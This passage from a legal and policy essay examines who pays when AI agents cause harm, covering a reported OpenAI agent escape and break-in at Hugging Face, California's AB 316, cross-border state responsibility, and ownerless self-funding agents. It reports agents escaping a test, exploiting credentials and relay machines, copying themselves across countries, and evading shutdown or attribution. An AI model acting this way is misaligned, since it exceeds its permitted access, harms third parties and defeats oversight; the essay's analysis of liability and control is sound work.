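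OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify and disclose misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had notified the affected organisations.

The later improvements may affect what a court orders, but they don't show that OpenAI was careful enough in July. Other labs having the same problem isn't much of a defence either. In a 1932 case, the owner of two tugboats argued that it wasn't negligent to go without radios because few tugs carried them. The court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. Pusateri's reply is stronger as a complaint about fairness, and another lawsuit partly addresses that complaint. On November 12,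 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for those nonprofits, lists other alleged incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are asking for a court order, not damages. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they lost money or property themselves, which could be a problem for the nonprofits because they were not hacked.

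### The autonomy defence and AB 316

Under a California law known as AB 316, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The victim still needs a valid claim, such as negligence, and has to prove every part of it. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, argue that other people were also at fault, and raise any other defence the law allows.

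OpenAI couldn't tell a California court that it owes nothing because the agents chose their own target. It could still use their autonomy to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because no reasonable developer would have predicted that the agents would cooperate on such a scale. But evidence can defeat that argument. A developer that has seen its agents escape in May and June will have trouble claiming in July that it couldn't have foreseen an escape.

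AB 316 is most useful against a company that modifies or uses someone else's model. Without it, the user might blame the model, and the developer might blame the user's instructions. Neither can now defend itself by claiming that the model acted on its own, so the court can consider what each company knew and could have prevented. The law applies only to civil cases, so it doesn't fill the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

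### Dividing a $10 million loss

A defendant's right to blame others can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and causes a $10 million loss. A court finds the developer 60% at fault for ignoring warnings, a contractor 30% at fault for setting up the test badly, and the company 10% at fault for leaving an old password in use. The contractor is insolvent and can't pay anything.

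The victim bears its own 10%, which leaves $9 million to recover. If each defendant owes only its own share, the developer pays $6 million and the victim loses the contractor's $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $9 million from the developer. The developer can then claim $3 million from the contractor, but if the contractor's creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, the developer will recover only $300,000.

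Some states use other rules. Under one such rule, the developer and the victim split the missing $3 million in proportion to their fault, 6 to 1. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally deny any compensation for negligence to a victim who was also careless.

| Rule | Developer pays | Victim's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $6 million | $4 million |
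| Missing share divided by fault | $8.57 million | $1.43 million |
| Joint and several liability | $9 million | $1 million |
| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | nothing | $10 million |

California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair costs, so the victim would recover $9 million there. For non-economic losses, such as distress, each defendant pays only its own share.

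The developer can fairly complain that it is paying 90% of the loss when it was 60% at fault. But someone has to bear the contractor's $3 million share, and the victim was much less to blame than the developer. The developer may also have chosen the contractor. If so, it could have checked the contractor's finances or required insurance, which the victim had no chance to do.

Joint liability is harder to justify for a defendant that was barely involved. Suppose the developer is insolvent and 55% at fault, and a cloud company is 5% at fault for missing a suspicious account. The contractor's and victim's shares of fault are the same as before. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the cloud company owes the whole $9 million. Victims' lawyers therefore have a strong reason to look for any solvent company that was even slightly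 careless.

### The cloud company and the owner of the relay machine

In the Hugging Face attack, agents used other people's accounts and machines. OpenAI says they stored stolen credentials and other files in a user's account at a company it calls only Organization 1. That user's login details were already exposed online. Agents also connected without a password to an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, took it over, and used it as a relay to reach other services.

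Hugging Face would struggle to win a claim against Modal. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the barriers between its customers, and OpenAI agrees. Hugging Face would have to show that Modal owed a duty to third parties and should have noticed what was happening inside one customer's machine. The claim would be stronger if Modal had received a specific warning and done nothing for days.

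Modal's customer is a more likely target for a lawsuit, because it left an application open to anyone. The customer could argue that it is like a car owner who leaves the keys in the ignition. If a thief takes the car and hits someone, courts in many states, including California, usually hold that the owner isn't liable unless special circumstances increased the danger. The customer was also a victim, since the agents used a machine it was renting.

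Making the relay's owner pay wouldn't prevent many attacks, either. A password on that application might have cost almost nothing, but the agents could have looked for one of the many other open machines. OpenAI could have stopped all 700 agents by ending one test. In Calabresi's terms, OpenAI was the least-cost avoider for the attack as a whole, even if the relay's owner could have protected its own machine more cheaply.

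JFrog, which makes the software store the agents escaped through, could also face a claim. OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw on July 6, but the agents used a different one. Hugging Face would have to show that JFrog owed it a duty of care and was careless, and a missed flaw doesn't prove carelessness. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help Hugging Face because only individuals can claim under them.

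A court might also reduce Hugging Face's compensation because of weaknesses in its own security. Agents found 14 of its users' credentials in a public dataset and exploited flaws in its servers. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have found the credentials and fixed the flaws earlier, though the users who exposed their credentials may deserve more of the blame.

### Proposals in Congress and the White House

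Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. How much a bill would help an injured outsider depends on whether it lets victims sue or leaves enforcement to the government, and whether they would have to prove carelessness. It also depends on whether they could recover the cost of an investigation when nothing was physically damaged, and whether the bill would replace stronger state laws such as AB 316.

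The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would address the main gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because developers could be liable even if nobody at the company meant to hack anyone. If the final law doesn't require victims to prove carelessness, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much that cost. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and it wouldn't override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

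Such a rule could be hard on developers of open-weight models. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but a developer that has published its model can't stop a stranger from running it. If the developer has to pay for any damage the model does afterwards, it may stop publishing models, including ones that small companies and researchers rely on. Congress could avoid this by making the agent's operator liable first, and the developer liable only for its own tests or for dangers it hid. The victim would then be worse off whenever the operator had no money, unless the law also required operators to carry insurance.

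The White House has offered outsiders less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. Refusing the exemption would preserve victims' existing claims but add no new ones. President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, though an executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Audits don't compensate anyone, but if a court ordered a company to hand over a critical audit, a victim could use it to show that the company knew about a danger.

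Liability may also discourage companies from telling the public what went wrong, because they may expect to pay for every break-in they disclose. OpenAI's report gives the dates of its missed warnings, which is what a victim's lawyer needs, and Ohm compared such reports to a confession. Wijk and colleagues worried that their investigation might make AI companies less willing to invite outsiders in after an incident, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about the report. The best answer is probably to make reporting compulsory and to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, so that developers don't end up better off by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

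## States whose territory AI uses or crosses

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, so a US court could hear a claim between them with little dispute over jurisdiction. Often, though, an AI system's machines, users and victims are in different countries. A country may supply electricity for computing that mostly serves people elsewhere, or an attacker may use machines on its territory to harm people abroad. Its government can set terms for data centres that connect to the country's grid, but it may not learn of an attack until it is over.

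### Ireland's data centres

In July 2026, Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, reported that data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015. Homes used 28%. Total consumption rose by 8,386 gigawatt-hours over the decade, and data centres accounted for 77% of the increase (6,423 gigawatt-hours). In Dublin and neighbouring Meath, data centres use roughly half of all metered electricity, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

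These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI, and the CSO doesn't record where the users are. But Ireland has little more than 1% of the EU's population, and several large US technology companies run European services from there, so most of the users are probably abroad. Ireland's grid has to carry the load, and the country's greenhouse gas accounts include emissions from gas burned in Irish power stations, whoever uses the electricity. In return, Ireland gets construction work, some jobs and local taxes. It also collects a lot of corporation tax from the same companies, though they might pay much of that even if their servers were elsewhere.

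In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to connect a data centre only if the electricity system could cope. The law firm William Fry says the criteria were strict enough to amount to a moratorium. The CRU published a new policy in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the policy's three main criteria for data centres above 10 MVA (about 10 megawatts) concern the data centre's own power supply, its use of renewable energy and its location.

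The CRU requires a new data centre to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to its maximum permitted draw from the grid. Within six years, new renewable projects in Ireland must also supply at least 80% of its annual demand. A 50 MW data centre running at full load all year would therefore need 50 MW of generation or storage. It would use 438 gigawatt-hours a year, of which about 350 would have to come from new renewables. Supplying that would take about 133 MW of wind turbines, if they averaged 30% of their maximum output.

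Ireland's rules go further than PJM's, which let a data centre connect without adding any supply. Irish data centres must also sell the output of their plants into the wholesale market, so other customers should benefit from the extra supply.

But the policy applies only to new connections. The CRU cites a forecast by the grid operator, EirGrid, that data centres will use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034 under contracts companies have already signed. That forecast may be too high. Its figure for data-centre demand in 2025 was 9.4 terawatt-hours, but the CSO measured less than 7.7. The two figures may not cover the same sites, though.

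French people's use of servers in Dublin does not give Ireland a legal claim against France. Ireland chose to connect the data centres and can charge them for what they cost the grid, much as Cloudflare can charge its customers. If Ireland charges too little, the remedy is to improve its connection policy.

### When a state answers for private conduct

A country can't collect payment from an attacker who uses its machines without permission, and the victim's country may ask why it didn't stop the attack. Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for deciding whose conduct counts as a state's.

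A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and ministries, even when they exceed their authority. It is also responsible for private people or companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. Although the International Law Commission's rules are not a treaty, courts apply most of those on attribution as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept that they must.

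The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make it responsible for everything the rebels did. To be responsible for their violations of the law, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred. A government that funds an AI company, buys its services or tests its models is even further from controlling an attack that the company's agents start by themselves. But if an army runs the agent, the state probably can't escape responsibility by saying the agent exceeded its instructions, because the agent is a tool the army chose to use.

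A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it, though this is rarer. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. It did hold Iran responsible for the students' conduct once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government that discovered a hostile AI agent on its territory and used it against a rival could become responsible for the agent's conduct in a similar way.

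### The duty to stop harm to other states

Even when a private attack doesn't count as the state's own conduct, the state may have broken a separate duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states from its territory. International lawyers call this duty due diligence. Discussions of it usually start with a dispute over a privately owned metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, provided the evidence is clear and convincing.

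Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and another $78,000 that the tribunal awarded for later damage. The smelter case is a rare example of a state compensating foreigners for harm a private company caused. But Canada had agreed by treaty to pay the first sum and submit the question of later damage to arbitration, and the award bound only Canada and the United States.

In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still found Albania responsible, because it watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it gave no warning. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It also said that control of territory doesn't by itself prove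 knowledge, though a victim state that can't investigate there may rely more on circumstantial evidence. Governments can't watch millions of rented servers as closely as Albania could watch a narrow strait from the shore.

The International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm in 2001. Under these, a state should require permission for risky activities, assess the danger and notify neighbours that might be harmed. But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They might apply if an AI agent made a chemical plant overheat, but probably not if it deleted a customer database. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, but they do have a duty under customary law to prevent serious environmental harm across borders.

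At the UN in 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" using information technology. Only states can commit such acts, so it is unclear how the norm applies to a private AI agent. Another is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits critical infrastructure. A later UN group added that states are not expected to monitor everything that happens on their networks.

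The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is clearer, but it binds no state because scholars and practitioners wrote it, at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. It concludes that the duty from the Corfu Channel case applies online. Under the manual, a state that knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory for a cyber operation with serious consequences for another state's rights must take feasible steps to end it. The duty also covers states that the data only crosses, although they will seldom know enough to act. The manual rejects a general duty to look for attacks in advance.

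Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them online. Finland, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say it does, and the African Union took the same view in its 2024 common position. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have doubted that states' practice yet supports a binding rule, and the United States has not accepted one. The doubters note that governments deliberately chose the word "should" in 2015. Supporters reply that the Corfu Channel duty was never limited to mines or ships, so it needs no special rule for computers. Supporters seem to have the better argument when a government knows about an attack and can easily stop it, but doubt is more reasonable when the government would have to search its networks to find the attack.

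### An attack through four countries

Suppose a small security company in Vancouver starts an AI agent built on an open-weight model. The agent exceeds its instructions, breaks into a machine that another business rents in the United States, and copies itself there. That copy does the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy attacks a manufacturer in India. (Palisade's agents took less than three hours to copy themselves through the same four countries.) The attack costs the manufacturer $50,000 a day. After three days, India traces it to a Finnish address and alerts Finland. A day later, Finnish authorities get the hosting company to stop the machine.

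| State | What its government knew | What it could have done | Jurisdiction | Evidence there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Nothing until investigators traced the agent back | Stop the operator's own machine, but not the copies | Over the operator and its assets | The operator's instructions and logs |
| United States | Nothing during the attack | Ask the cloud company to isolate the machine, if warned | Over the break-in to the US machine | Cloud records linking Canada to Finland |
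| Finland | Told on day three | Have the hosting company stop the attack | Over the break-in to the Finnish machine | The agent's files and network traffic |
| India | Told by the victim | Block the traffic and alert Finland | Over the damage in India | The damaged systems and repair bills |

On these facts, none of the three other governments is responsible for the attack, because none of them directed the agent and Finland acted quickly once it knew. The manufacturer had lost $200,000 by then, and its claim is against the Vancouver company.

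If Finland had ignored the warning for ten more days, the manufacturer would have lost another $500,000. India could argue that Finland owes compensation for this part of the loss because it could have prevented it. Finland might reply that the agent would have moved to another machine. That defence would be good if the agent already had copies elsewhere, but weak if the Finnish machine was the only one attacking India.

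The American cloud company may have noticed odd traffic on the first day. A company's knowledge doesn't automatically count as its government's, so the United States would not have broken a duty by failing to act on traffic nobody had told it about. This gives governments a bad incentive to require less reporting from cloud companies, because they could be blamed for ignoring what is reported.

More than one country's courts can hear parts of the case, and no general rule decides which goes first. India's Information Technology Act covers offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India. It also lets victims claim compensation. A special officer hears claims up to 50 million rupees (roughly half a million dollars), and civil courts hear larger ones. The manufacturer would probably have to collect in Canada, where the operator's money is. Canadian courts generally enforce a foreign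 money judgment if the case had a real and substantial connection to the country that decided it, and damage in India should meet that test.

Getting the evidence may take longer than the attack did. India has treaties with Canada and the United States under which their authorities collect evidence for each other's criminal cases. It seems to have none with Finland, so an Indian court would send a formal request. Canada, Finland and the United States, but not India, belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which gives members a round-the-clock contact network and a quick way to preserve data.

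A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. US authorities can order a provider to keep records for 90 days and then renew the order for another 90. If the provider then deleted the records, the answer to an average request would come about four months too late. The manufacturer could also ask a US federal court directly for evidence to use in its Indian case. The court can order the cloud company to hand over many kinds of records, though privacy law limits what the company can reveal about the contents of a customer's files.

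The manufacturer can't take a government to the International Court of Justice, so India would have to bring the claim itself. India and Canada have excluded disputes between Commonwealth members from the cases they accept in advance, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Finland has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so it may be the only one of the three that India could take there without a new agreement. India's other exclusions could still block that case.

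### How one US order cut off users worldwide

The United States reached users in other countries much faster in June 2026, because it could give orders to a company. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

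The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help people find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

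The order's legal basis was uncertain. A user who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's parameters, so it is debatable whether Anthropic exported anything. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress would also have had less need for the Remote Access Security Act if the department already had power over remote access.

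The government could argue that access to a model amounts to export because a competitor can train a new model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court had less reason to settle the question.

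On June 26 the government let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Foreign customers had lost the models for nearly three weeks. If a German company's 200 employees each lost an hour of work a day, at $40 an hour, the outage would have cost the company $96,000 over its 12 full working days. Many customers could have switched to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find and change every connection to it, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned.

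Those customers were not party to the decision, which was made by a government they didn't elect. They would have trouble recovering their losses from anyone, because service contracts commonly excuse a supplier that must obey a government order. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that French President Emmanuel Macron warned at a G7 meeting about the danger of companies switching off access, and promised more funding for France's own AI industry.

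The order also affects what counts as a feasible step under the duty of due diligence. If the United States can get a company to disable a model worldwide in one evening, it can't easily claim that it has no way to stop a harmful AI service run by an American company. But the order cut off hospitals, programmers and everyone else who used the models lawfully, so a state should normally be expected to suspend the account causing harm before it considers suspending the whole service. Neither measure would have helped against the agent in Finland, which used an open-weight model and didn't depend on the model developer's servers.

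### What governments promised in November 2026

On November 9, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed that day, and others could still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, after Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined. Canada and Finland are on both lists, but India and the United States are on neither.

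The text comes closest to addressing compensation where governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Its stated reasons include protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty. It doesn't specify who should pay, how much, or in which country's courts. The manufacturer in India could not base a claim on it even if India had signed.

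The signatories give slightly more attention to assistance. They see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Finland would therefore not have broken the declaration by ignoring India's warning. Developers made a firmer promise to install ways of shutting down models within their control, but this doesn't cover copies on other people's machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

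In Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal for states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The appeal doesn't bind states, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

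A framework limited to these subjects would not compensate anyone, but rules on sharing information about incidents could still save victims money. In the four-country case, the manufacturer would have saved $50,000 for each day sooner that India's warning reached Finland.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be as accountable as the makers of other trusted technologies, including aviation and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The nuclear comparison is useful because states have treaties on who pays when a nuclear accident crosses a border. These generally make the plant's operator liable without proof of carelessness, require it to carry insurance or other financial security, and give jurisdiction to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. A similar treaty for AI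 could save the manufacturer from having to search for a court and make it more likely that the Vancouver company could pay.

Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is itself liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, relying partly on the treaty, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Governments are unlikely to accept such a rule for AI agents. Few organisations can launch a satellite, and they need a government's permission, but anyone with a suitable computer can start an agent without their government knowing.

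## Systems with no reachable owner or no off switch

The manufacturer in India knew that a company in Vancouver had started the agent. If investigators had traced the agent only to an anonymous account, the manufacturer would have had nobody to sue. Alternatively, they might have found the person who started it and learned that he or she couldn't turn it off. Hu and Rong argue that both situations can arise with AI built on blockchains and open computing markets, and that the main proposals for regulating AI assume neither will happen.

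### Two gaps and six layers

Hu and Rong use "accountability gap" for cases where nobody can identify a person responsible for a system, and "incapacitation gap" for cases where the responsible person is known but can't change or stop it. Either gap can arise at any of six layers, and one company may control a layer or many people may share it.

| Layer | One company in control | Nobody in control |
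|---|---|---|
| Model | Only the developer has the parameters | Strangers have copied and altered an open-weight model |
| Training | The developer's own data centre | Contributors who don't know one another |
| Computing | A cloud account | Sealed chips that anyone can rent anonymously |
| Harness | The developer's own product | Versions that anyone can alter, or that alter themselves |
| Identity | A named customer | No traceable person |
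| Ownership | A company that can override the agent | An agent with its own money and no override |

In their view, a system can be out of reach even if control isn't completely lost at every layer, because partial losses add up. A cloud company's power to suspend an account, for example, matters less if the agent uses an open-weight model.

The layers also give authorities more places to intervene. An agent needs a model, a chip, electricity and usually some way to pay and communicate. Anyone who can cut off one of these may stop it, unless it can quickly find a replacement. Hu and Rong's argument is therefore strongest for agents that can switch suppliers easily.

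They argue that either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation, but the difference matters a lot to a victim who wants compensation, because someone who can't stop a program can still pay for what it does. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) cites the case as guidance on AI liability because the program caused its damage without further direction from Morris.

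A victim who can't identify anyone responsible is worse off. A researcher interviewed by Harvard Gazette (2026) compares ownerless agents to wild animals, because you have no legal recourse if a fox bites you. The researcher adds that someone's pit bull would probably hurt you more, so lacking an owner doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous, although access to money makes it much more dangerous.

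### Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main precedent for the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that doesn't involve AI. People pay into a shared pool and later withdraw to a different account, which makes it hard for outsiders to match withdrawals with deposits. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. The developers gave up their power to change the main pools.

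In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* reports that prosecutors accused him of laundering $1.2 billion, and that the court found he had consciously accepted a significant chance that the money came from crime. According to DL News, Pertsev had argued that the software ran partly on autopilot and that he did not decide who used it. He appealed, and Tornado Cash kept running in the meantime. His lawyer was still arguing against the verdict at an industry event in 2026 (DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026)).

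Hu and Rong conclude that deterrence failed, because sending Pertsev to prison had no effect on the mixer's code. That conclusion seems premature. A prison sentence is meant to deter people who might write the next mixer, and the survival of this one doesn't show how many of them the sentence deterred.

US sanctions had more effect on Tornado Cash itself. Hu and Rong cite research finding that its volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied, although the contracts stayed on the blockchain. Users challenged the sanctions, arguing that contracts nobody can change are not property. A trial judge disagreed, but in 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, as the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) explains. The same argument might one day protect an ownerless agent, since the Treasury had power to block property in which a foreign person has an interest.

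### Models trained by many contributors

Pooled training spreads control over how a model is made. Hu and Rong give Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2 as examples. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Contributors' machines around the world ran the attempts, and separate training nodes used the results to update the model and sent the new version back to those machines.

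Hu and Rong cite Long (2024), who warns of a "No-Off Problem", in which no single party may be able to halt a collectively trained model. Neither INTELLECT-2 nor Covenant-72B fully showed this problem during training. Whoever ran INTELLECT-2's training nodes could have stopped updating the model. Covenant-72B's organisers adjusted a training setting partway through, which suggests they could also have ended the run, and Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts. A contributor could only have withdrawn a few machines.

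The problem becomes more serious once participants have copies of the parameters. If the organisers stopped a run because the model had become dangerous, a group of contributors could continue from the last saved version. They would need enough chips and would have to agree on who collects the updates, but they wouldn't need the organisers' permission. Nobody can recall copies of the finished model once it has been made public.

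Suppose 50 contributors each supply 2% of the computing for a model, and a stranger later uses it to do $1 million of damage. If each contributor were liable in proportion to the computing it supplied, each would pay $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $1 million from any one of them. A contributor with eight B200s owns about $400,000 of equipment, so that contributor may well be worth suing.

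A court would first have to decide whether a contributor caused the harm. Pooled training continues when participants leave, so any one of them can say that the model would have existed anyway. But all 50 could say this, and courts sometimes reject the argument when several contributions together produce a harm. A better defence is lack of control, since a contributor usually doesn't choose the training data, test the model or decide whether to release it. The organisers do these things, so they should be responsible for doing them carefully. A contributor who knows that the group is building a model for break-ins is in a much weaker position.

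A court may treat contributors who vote on a project and share its profits as business partners, who are normally liable for the partnership's debts. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim of this kind proceed against several large investors in Lido, a cryptocurrency service governed by its token holders. A pooled AI project could reduce this risk by forming a company, which would also give victims a defendant.

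### Agents that pay for their own computing

Spore.fun was an experiment in agents that raise money, rent computing and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which offers sealed computing on rented machines, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025).

Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and promoted it on the social network X. If the tokens' total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to delete itself. The agents paid for their chips with the money they raised.

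The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, all of them were gone. The original survived with $114,072 in its wallet, enough to rent an A100 at $1.50 an hour for more than eight years if the money kept its value. Cutting off an agent's funding is difficult once it has savings like these.

According to Hu and Rong's 2025 study, the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. The developers also repeatedly changed the agents' software to protect new tokens from traders who bought up the supply the moment it appeared. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and it required automated accounts to have a verified phone number. Hu and Rong's 2026 paper cites the 2025 study as its source, but says that even the people who deployed the agents could not inspect them, seize their funds or terminate them. The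 developers may have given up the switch later, but the 2026 paper gives no evidence of this, so the earlier, more detailed account is more reliable.

In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) describes a more worrying hypothetical agent called Lucy. Lucy moves money into a wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server, and may keep reproducing until nobody can tell where it came from. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, California knew whom to sue. Lopez writes that nobody has documented a system like Lucy, but that no technological barrier prevents one.

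The evidence supports Lopez on this point. Spore.fun shows that agents can fund themselves and reproduce, but its founders were known and could intervene. Palisade's agents copied themselves onto other people's machines, but the researchers had told them to. No documented case combines self-copying, independent funding and an unknown owner. Lopez has a reason to stress the danger, because he runs the AI Rights Institute, which promotes its own framework for AI accountability. The lack of known cases is fairly weak reassurance, because an anonymous agent that pays its bills looks much like any other customer.

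Such an agent might cost outsiders very little, because the chip's owner gets rent and the utility gets paid for the power. Outsiders bear costs if the agent harms someone, or if it runs out of money and starts hijacking machines instead of renting them.

People may also create ownerless agents on purpose. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) warns of "strategic ownership dissolution", in which someone designs an AI to evade attribution and so avoid taxes or regulation. The person behind the agent still collects the profits and leaves others with the losses.

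### Registering agents

Registration would help most with the accountability gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check an agent's authority each time it acts, and the registry could revoke that authority. Lopez explains that the Agent Name Service, a more modest project the Linux Foundation launched in November, would let people look up who is behind an agent, much as the internet's name system does for websites.

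U.S. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would require consumer AI agents to keep records and act only within permissions the user can withdraw, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Operators would pay to register, and businesses would pay to check registrations. The easiest way to evade the system is not to register, so a registry works only if banks, cloud companies and websites refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Such refusals would not stop an agent that breaks into their systems. An operator could also register under a stolen name, or pay someone with no assets to be listed as the responsible person.

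Reid and colleagues find that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so refusal by the parties those agents deal with is important. If a hundred cloud companies require registration and one does not, unregistered agents will go to that one.

### Duties on the people who build protocols

Hu and Rong would put more of the responsibility on the people who design the systems that agents rely on. They prefer rules that software enforces when an agent acts to rules backed by punishment afterwards. They compare software-enforced rules to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the law.

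ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 creates registries of agents' identities, reputations and verified work, and an agent that doesn't register can't be found or build a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. A service could add a condition that blocks agents with poor reputations from starting a job.

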